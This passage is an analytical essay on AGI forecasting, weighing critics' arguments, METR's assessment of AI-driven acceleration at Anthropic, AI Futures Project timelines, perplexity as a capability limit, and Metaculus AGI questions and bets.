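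### Planning over long periods

Long-range planning means choosing steps toward a distant goal, breaking them into smaller ones, and adjusting the plan when circumstances change. In 2025, a panel of 24 researchers assembled by the AAAI listed it among the basic weaknesses of current systems, along with continual learning and memory for past events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

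The best reply to critics who say AI systems can't plan is the growth of METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks these systems can complete by how long the tasks take human experts. A week-long software project requires planning. But a software agent gets feedback within minutes when its code fails a test. Planning is harder when the consequences arrive weeks later and nobody has specified what success looks like.

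Huxiu reports that an AI system running a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without proper thought, and lost $62,000 in four months. These are failures of planning and judgment that a coding benchmark would miss. Still, this is one shop, and plenty of new shops lose money under human managers. A fair test would give several AI systems and several people similar shops and the same starting money, then compare their accounts after a year.

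### Originality

Current models recombine existing ideas well, but Aguirre uses "originality" only for building new frameworks. Goertzel says Astra lacks a "creative spark," by which he seems to mean something similar. A weaker criticism is that models can only repeat their training data.

A mathematical result from 2026 refutes the weaker criticism. OpenAI's internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The solution can't have been in the training data, because nobody had found one. It also came much sooner than many experts expected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%.

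The proof only partly answers Goertzel's criticism, because people had chosen the problem, stated it precisely and spent decades explaining why it mattered. *Continual Learning Exam* describes a scale of learning abilities in which an agent on the fourth tier receives a research problem and designs the investigation itself, while an agent on the fifth also decides which problems are worth studying. Work like the Navier–Stokes proof is evidence for the fourth tier at most. The evidence on choosing what to study is much less favorable. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

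Most people never solve a famous problem or found a field of research either. If AGI means matching people across a wide range of tasks, an AI's originality should be compared with the kind that ordinary jobs require, such as a teacher finding a new way to explain fractions.

### From a missing ability to a distant date

If a definition of AGI requires an ability that current systems lack, then AGI in that sense does not exist yet. To conclude that it is also far away, critics must assume that larger models, more reinforcement learning or better engineering will not soon close the gap. They often leave this assumption unstated.

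*AGI Progress Report*, a letter by the AI researcher Andrew Ng from the early years of large language models, is a typical case. Ng observed that people could learn many things that AI agents could not, and described the year's progress as one year of "what might be a 50- or 100-year journey". He was right about the difference in learning, but he gave no reason to expect the journey to take 50 years rather than ten.

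For each gap he saw in mid-2024 models, Aguirre estimated how likely it was that human-level ability would come from scaling, from adding known techniques, or from new research.

| Ability | Scaling | Known techniques | New research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and memory | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| Planning | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Avoiding invented facts | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| World models | 20% | 50% | 30% |
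| Originality | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Aguirre concludes that AI is "quite on-track" for broadly superhuman intelligence using existing or known methods. By his own estimates, though, a system with all 14 abilities in his full table, not counting sentience, may well require at least one new idea. If the abilities were independent, the chance that none of them needs new research would be only 14%. He says they are not independent, and with the greatest possible overlap the chance would be 70%. He also thinks that AI could speed up its own development without some of them.

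Even if a missing ability requires a new idea, finding it may not take decades, particularly with so many talented, well-funded people looking for it. ARC-AGI-3 scores jumped within six months, so critics shouldn't assume that a gap will last. A critic who defends a distant date should explain why a particular gap will persist, for example because the training data doesn't exist or because feedback takes years to arrive. The gap in continual learning over months of work is more likely to last than most, since developers can't compress a year of a real job into an afternoon of training.

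### The AAAI survey of March 2025

Critics often support the missing premise with a survey from the AAAI panel's report. In that survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students (AAAI 2025, introduction). But respondents chose which topics to answer, and about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI. The 76% may therefore come from far fewer than 475 people, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

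The question was about a method, not a date, so someone who expected a new technique to produce AGI by 2028 could still answer "very unlikely". The phrase "current AI approaches" has also become harder to interpret. If it includes reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning and harnesses with memory, developments since then are evidence against the majority's view. If it means only larger models trained on more text, the majority may have been right, but developers have also used other methods.

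Since the survey, AI systems have nearly saturated ARC-AGI-2, and METR's time horizons have grown to about a working week. These results don't prove that scaling will reach AGI, but the respondents answered before seeing them. The survey shows what a largely academic group thought in early 2025, and forecasters should give it little weight until someone repeats it.

About 62% of respondents also thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. This result is harder to interpret. Marcus takes the rules that Astra writes for itself in unfamiliar games as support for symbolic AI, but someone else could argue that a neural network learned to write them without engineers building in that ability.

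### The argument from commercial interest

Some critics object to the idea of AGI itself, whatever current systems can do. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender call AGI "a vague signifier" whose definitions mainly suit the people selling it. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) cites a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender argue that promises of AGI attract private and public money, help fend off regulation, and distract from social problems that people could address now.

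Fortune (2025) noted that predictions of imminent AGI help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the AGI narrative makes it harder for researchers to set productive goals.

The profit definition is a good example of what Hanna and Bender mean, because it measures commercial success rather than intelligence. A mediocre system with a billion customers might earn $100 billion, while a brilliant one would earn nothing if its owner gave it away. A profit threshold may still be useful in a contract.

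Commercial interest affects how much an announcement is worth as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model meets some fixed definition of AGI. Suppose also that the company would announce AGI with 95% probability if this were true and 60% if it were false, because the announcement helps sales either way. By Bayes' rule, hearing the announcement raises the reader's estimate to

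0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 15%

If the company would make the announcement equally often in both cases, the estimate should stay at 10%. It should not fall below 10% merely because the company wants money.

Motives can also affect the evidence. Marcus complains that enthusiasts got early access to Astra while sceptics did not, so the first reviews probably leaned towards praise.

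Arguments about why executives talk about AGI sometimes include claims about what the models can do, which need separate support. Hanna and Bender say chatbots are proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) says that the mythology around AGI masks the "shallowness" of current models. Developers train models partly by having them predict words, but that doesn't limit what the trained models can do. Both texts date from June 2025, and a shallow word predictor is a poor description of the systems that solved open mathematical problems in 2026.

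### Naming the evidence in advance

A critic who says that AI lacks an ability should be able to say what evidence would show that AI has it. Otherwise the critic can dismiss any success after the fact as "not real learning" or "not real creativity". If AGI means matching people, the observations below would be reasonable criteria. Each compares AI with people, so none requires more of a machine than a competent person could manage.

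| Ability | Observation that would count |
|---|---|
| Continual learning | After three months in one workplace, an agent outperforms a fresh copy of itself by as much as an employee with three months' experience outperforms a new hire, and keeps its earlier skills |
| Learning from little data | In a field with no published examples, a system matches the median trained person after seeing the same number of cases |
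| Reliability | In 20 attempts at each of many private tasks, with the instructions reworded each time, a system fails no more often than a competent professional |
| Long-range planning | Over a year, AI systems running small shops do at least as well as the median human manager with the same starting money |
| Originality | Experts who don't know the source find a system's own research questions worth pursuing as often as those of working researchers |

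Some critics have publicly stated their criteria in advance. Chollet and his colleagues published the scoring rule for ARC-AGI-3 before any model did well, and he later admitted that he had underestimated the speed of progress. Marcus put his requirements into a public bet. On the day Astra launched, he conceded that the model looked like a genuine advance but denied that it was AGI. This partial change of mind is useful because he had already named symbolic world models as a missing ability.

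Walsh's prediction that Astra will fail at something an eight-year-old can do is close to testable, but he would have to name the tasks before anyone tries them. Bach's standard is measurable in principle, since researchers can count training data and computing, but he would need to say how little of each is enough. Goertzel's creative spark is the hardest to test. He could describe a piece of work that would convince him, and then judge examples without knowing whether a person or a machine had made them.

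## From automated AI research to superintelligence

AI may help to develop the abilities it lacks, and most claims that superintelligence is imminent rest on this idea. In this scenario, AI takes over the programming at an AI company and then the rest of its research, including the choice of experiments. Research speeds up, each model helps to build a better successor, and the company soon has AI that outperforms the best experts at everything.

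Any of these steps could fail even if the ones before it succeed. AI could write all of a company's code and still pick poor experiments. AI systems that were excellent researchers could spend most of their time waiting for computing power. A system that excelled at AI research, where software can score many of the results, could still be mediocre at running a hospital.

### Milestones and the model that links them

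The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a series of milestones and estimates when AI will reach them.

| Milestone | Condition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
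| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or exceeds top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | At virtually all cognitive tasks, AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional |

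The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" in its forecast charts to mean TED-AI, a much higher bar than matching a typical adult. The conditions for AC and SAR depend on what a company would choose, so they don't require picking a benchmark. But no company actually has to make that choice, and outsiders can only ask a company's staff what they would prefer.

The model connects the milestones in three stages:

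1. It estimates when AC will arrive by extending a trend in AI's coding ability. It bends the trend down if growth in chips, investment or staff is likely to slow, and up to account for the help that AI gives researchers.
2. It estimates how long AI will take to get from AC to SAR. This depends mainly on "research taste", meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding lets a company run experiments sooner, but the supply of computing power for experiments limits the gain.
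3. It simulates what happens once AI does all the research. AI's taste keeps improving, but new ideas also get harder to find.

Progress in the last stage could speed up or slow down. Suppose AI's research ability takes 12 months to double. If each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, the next three take about 10, 8 and 6 months, and all the doublings together, however many there are, take less than five years. If each takes 120% as long, the next three take about 14, 17 and 21 months, and progress slows. In the project's simulations, the time from SAR to ASI ranges from a few months to much longer, and some runs stall until the company gets more computing power.

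The model's weakest step is from SAR to TED-AI. The model mainly tracks AI's ability to do AI research, and the group calls its conversion of this into general ability "very rough".

### Extrapolating from uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so AI's contribution is uplift minus one. The AI Futures Project's favourite simple method assumes that this contribution doubles at regular intervals.

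Suppose coding uplift is 2 today and AI would count as an Automated Coder (AC) at an uplift of 9. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 8, which takes three doublings. AC is 18 months away if each doubling takes six months, and 36 months away if each takes 12.

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, used a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an AC threshold of 20. Uplift minus one would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the resulting date as May 2028.

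The starting uplift is hard to estimate. An earlier METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was an underestimate because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. The table changes the starting uplift and keeps Kokotajlo's other two numbers.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
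|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The doubling time comes largely from the same kind of survey. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later model, Mythos Preview, was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The doubling time is still correct if staff always exaggerate the gain by the same proportion, but it is too short if they exaggerate more as their enthusiasm grows.

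In a review published in May, METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier Anthropic survey. It criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

The amount of code written is a more objective measure, but it is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents must still have more than doubled researchers' output. His calculation, which some of his colleagues dispute, assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Chen and Stratton's finding that more code did not bring significantly more finished work is a reason for caution.

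Two other methods, one based on METR's time horizons and the other on AI companies' revenue, gave Kokotajlo similar dates for AC, which somewhat reassured him. But he chose the main numbers for all three methods, and the group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced such choices.

### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

The best outside evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

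METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training, computing power, staffing and AI use, but did not ask to try the models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but that Anthropic could decline requests for information.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could first use it, and compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

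| Analysis of AECI scores | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other assumptions about benchmark difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. It gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The main analysis may have understated the scores of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a period before late 2025, so the later rise may look steeper than it would against a longer record.

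In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump, at Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. With the newer unreleased models included, progress continued at the faster rate, which makes a lasting acceleration more likely.

METR was confident that the acceleration was not due to faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It judged that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. One employee told METR that researchers used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the best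 internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence.

Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

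METR's judgment is still worth much more than a company's own announcement, because its staff saw the data and had no stake in a high figure. But the public evidence alone supports only a range from barely any acceleration to almost a tripling. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. This is a partial alternative explanation, because a new training method can speed up progress even if AI does none of the research.

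Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". A company reaches it when its models improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence. She may be right, but METR compared current progress with a 19-month average, which is lower than the fastest sustained rate that the threshold uses.

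METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, one indicator in the private version of the Risk Report implied a factor of 1.97.

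### From a doubling to a date in 2027

AI must speed up researchers much more than twofold to double the pace of overall AI progress. Cotra explains this by dividing progress between two sources, training compute and better software. If software supplied between half and two-thirds of past progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.

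Software improvements need both researchers and computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the pace of improvement through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that the necessary uplift today is about 10. She notes that this is close to the 12 that employees reported. An uplift of 10 is as if each researcher could fit ten days of thinking, typing and meetings into one day. This is worth more than having ten times as many staff, because people get in one another's way.

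Cotra warns that this could compound, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The AI Futures Project responded to METR within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR's main estimate gives almost the same result, since 80% of its extra 0.9 is 0.72, which makes a factor of 1.72. All the forecasters now expected SAR in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving by the end of that year. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

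They used several methods to estimate when SAR will arrive:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
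| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | 2027, if software alone can sustain an explosion |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

These methods share data, so their agreement is weaker support than six independent results would be. The February date is also the least reliable. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. Filtering keeps only the few runs that happened to match, but the mismatch may mean that the model itself is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch and reached no strong conclusion.

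The forecast is also sensitive to METR's central estimate. If Anthropic's pace were 1.3 times the old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI would be only 1.24 times.

Under the group's definitions, TED-AI only has to match the top experts, while ASI has to be far ahead of them. Some commentators therefore overstate this forecast when they call it a forecast of superintelligence in 2027.

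### Experimental compute and the step beyond research

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later became more sceptical, as he explains in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). His main objection is that METR studied whether AI is automating AI research, not whether automated research leads to AI that can do everything else. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often doubt that later step. They argue that progress will have to wait for data from fields outside AI research, which no number of excellent AI researchers can collect instantly.

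His point about the evidence is correct. But a company could set its AI researchers to work on the missing abilities, including learning from fewer examples, and so need less data. This would help most where a simulation or an automatic check can replace real-world feedback, and least where results take months to appear, as in teaching a class or managing a firm.

Tadepalli's objection about experimental compute concerns the present speed-up. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to give them more computing power, so he thinks Anthropic's supply has probably grown faster than its past trend. A model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research shows why this matters:

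pace of software progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is the speed of research labour and C is the amount of experimental compute, each relative to its trend. The table assumes that software supplied two-thirds of past progress and training compute supplied the rest.

| Labour (L) | Experimental compute (C) | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.76 |
| 5.3 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.0 |

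The first row agrees with the figure that Tadepalli takes from the model, and the second is very close to the 1.75 in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The last two rows show that doubling experimental compute cuts the labour speed-up needed to double the pace from 5.3 to 3, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Tadepalli (2026) concludes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration.

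Whether that compute counts as a separate cause depends partly on how we treat indirect effects. If Anthropic bought it because AI had made researchers more productive, AI was still an indirect cause. But the distinction matters for forecasts because better models can raise uplift for every researcher within days, while a company can't keep doubling its supply of chips that quickly.

Tadepalli also finds the reported uplifts implausible. He calculates that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to keep using frontier AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up only 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

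That comparison understates the total effect of AI, because OpenAI asked what people would give up to use its best AI instead of GPT-5.2, which was already useful. It also concerns OpenAI, not Anthropic. But asking what people would give up is a better method than asking for a multiple, because a researcher who remembers one unusually productive afternoon can easily report an uplift of 12x. Anthropic should ask its staff the same question, with no AI as the alternative.

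Tadepalli also argues that Google DeepMind has caught up. In the autumn, two Gemini 4 models scored highly against OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, although many people had expected those two companies to pull away because they had better internal models to do their research. Catching up should have been difficult if a lead in internal AI produced a decisive lead in progress. This is evidence against a runaway lead so far, but not against a general acceleration across all three companies.

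Naam found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. This also fits poorly with rapid self-improvement, since the time horizon should grow faster if a company's AI is rapidly speeding up its own progress. However, the finding covers only four months at one company.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In a November debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave 2040 as his median forecast for full automation. He still saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, about two years after the debate.

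Patel, a podcaster, has instead shortened his forecast for superintelligence. Earlier in 2026 he would have put it at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics, which shows how quickly AI can excel in an expert field where answers are easy to check. Work in AI research is only partly easy to check, because software can score an experiment but can't judge whether it was worth running.

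### How the group's forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project's dates first moved later and then earlier.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder, slightly stronger than AC | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | AC | Mid-2032 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | November 2027 |
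| August 2026 | Halstead | AC | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | AC | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters | SAR | During 2027 |

The November forecast is a bigger change than it looks, because SAR is a harder milestone than AC. In August, Lifland gave even odds that AI would automate coding by January 2030. In November, he expected AI to surpass human researchers in 2027.

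The two main changes to the forecast had different causes. In December 2025 the group's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mostly because the forecasters had changed how they modelled AI's help with research. The biggest cause of the November change was new evidence, METR's assessment. New evidence is a better reason to change a forecast than a revised modelling method, but readers can't see much of it.

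The forecasts behind these medians are also very uncertain. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that AC would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

The title of *AI 2027* has caused lasting confusion about what its team predicted. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the year he considered most likely, and that his median was already 2028. Other members of the team had later medians. The mode can come years before the median when the range of possible dates has a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance, 2028 12%, 2029 10%, 2030 8% and 2031 7%, with the rest spread over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2031, the year the running total passes 50%.

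A news report that the forecasters "predicted superintelligence in 2027" therefore presents their mode as their median. Reports can also mislead by using old figures. In January 2026 the group clarified how its forecasts had changed since *AI 2027*, and it published new ones in August. An article that repeated the January figures in October was out of date, and by mid-November the August figures were too.

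### Measuring superintelligence by how well a model predicts text

If AI might surpass human experts within a few years, governments and companies need a way to measure how far ahead it is. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

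Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, where the model gave each actual token a probability pᵢ before seeing it,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1, but no model can reach that on ordinary text because writers make choices nobody can predict.

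Perplexity takes little compute to measure, needs no human graders, and saturates less suddenly than an exam. Predicting the last line of an unpublished proof takes some mathematical ability, so a better predictor is often a more capable model.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make an agent much more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company that had reached an agreed perplexity limit could keep improving its agents this way.

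Fixed limits on training compute have a related weakness, because they would allow more capable models every year as algorithms improve. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to recent gains, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated.

Perplexity also has no natural human reference point, because people don't assign probabilities to the next word as part of their jobs. A fall from 4 to 3.5 would not show whether a system had become better than the best human at physics or at advising surgeons. That would still require a direct comparison with top experts, and perplexity could at most indicate when to make one.

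## Forecasting questions, bets and the record of past predictions

People can judge a forecast only if they have agreed in advance what would count as right or wrong. Forecasting sites and bettors do this with resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling a question.

### From a slogan to a question

On 31 August 2026, Elon Musk wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital "at a superhuman level by the end of next year". This is better than most such statements because it has a deadline and excludes physical work. But "anything" makes it too easy to refute, since a single digital task at which some person still beats every AI would refute it. The prediction also doesn't specify whom the AI has to beat to count as "superhuman".

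A question that could settle the matter might read: "By 31 December 2027, will one AI system beat a leading professional on at least 95 of 100 computer-based tasks, drawn at random from a list published a year earlier, according to experts who don't know whose work they are judging?" The numbers are all judgement calls, and if Musk thought that 95 was too many or the list unfair, he could object before the deadline. If he objected only afterwards, nobody could tell whether he meant it or was making an excuse.

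Some questions are easier to settle but reveal less. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that a major AI lab would claim during 2025 to have developed AGI. Anyone can settle that question by reading the labs' announcements, but the answer shows only what the labs claim.

### Two Metaculus questions

Two Metaculus questions have become common reference points for forecasts of AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) has less demanding criteria than *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). The prediction market Manifold has a copy of Barnett's question, under the same title, that repeats its conditions in full.

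| | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which test what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a large exam-style question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
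| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark, counting only the first answer |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, using the screen and normal controls, after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 car, or something equivalent, from instructions a person could read |

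In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Both questions require one unified system, so combining four specialist programs would not qualify. For example, the system should be able to explain an answer or report its progress while it builds the car.

The general question can resolve in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets every condition, its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it does, or a committee of Barnett and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. A company could therefore resolve the question by credibly announcing that its system meets the conditions, but not by simply declaring that it has built AGI.

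### How one condition can set the date

A question with four conditions resolves when a system meets the last of them. If AI meets the other three conditions on the general list in 2026 but no robot builds the car until 2031, the question resolves as 2031.

The awkward condition on the weak list is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s Atari platform game in which the player must make long sequences of correct moves before earning any points. Blockchain News reported in February 2026 that Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School had said leading models already met several of the other conditions. Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzle games suggest that a current model might manage Montezuma's Revenge too, although it runs in real time and the puzzle games do not. But no company earns anything by exploring the game's 24 rooms, so the date this condition is met may depend on when someone tries.

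If interpreted strictly, the SAT condition could disqualify every frontier model, including those that can easily score well on the exam. Developers train these models on much of the public internet, which contains far more than ten SAT exams.

The car matters most for the general question. Astra's failure to insert plugs suggests that fitting small parts together may still be difficult. But one successful demonstration is enough, so a team could fail 50 times and then submit a video of a successful attempt.

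The conditions of the general question may also be too easy to meet. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model, unable to create new abilities for itself, could still meet them. Traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, but only seven people had traded.

### How the medians have moved

The community median is the date by which Metaculus forecasters collectively give the question a 50% chance of having resolved. Longterm Wiki preserved the February and March 2026 figures in this table. A dash means there is no figure for that question in that month.

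| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 | – |
| June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | – |
| September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | – |
| Mid-October 2025 | 15 August 2027 | October 2033 |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| 6 December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 |

The median forecast for general AI moved three and a half years closer in 14 months. The latest figure combines the views of about 1,900 forecasters, and Metaculus lists the AI Futures Project's November forecast among the factors that could bring it closer still. The two forecasts are compatible because AI could outperform human researchers in 2027 even if no robot could yet build the car that the Metaculus question requires.

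The weak median moved in the opposite direction during 2025, to later dates, even though models were improving. In June, Metaculus forecasters thought there was a 25% chance that the question would resolve before 20 November 2025. As that date approached without a qualifying demonstration, forecasters had to drop the dates that had passed, which made the median later even if they had not changed their minds about AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed the question as still open on 4 September 2026.

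A news report that gives "the Metaculus date for AGI" should therefore specify the question and when the figure was retrieved. In mid-October 2025, the two questions' medians were about six years apart.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on 30 December 2024. They chose ten tasks, and if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

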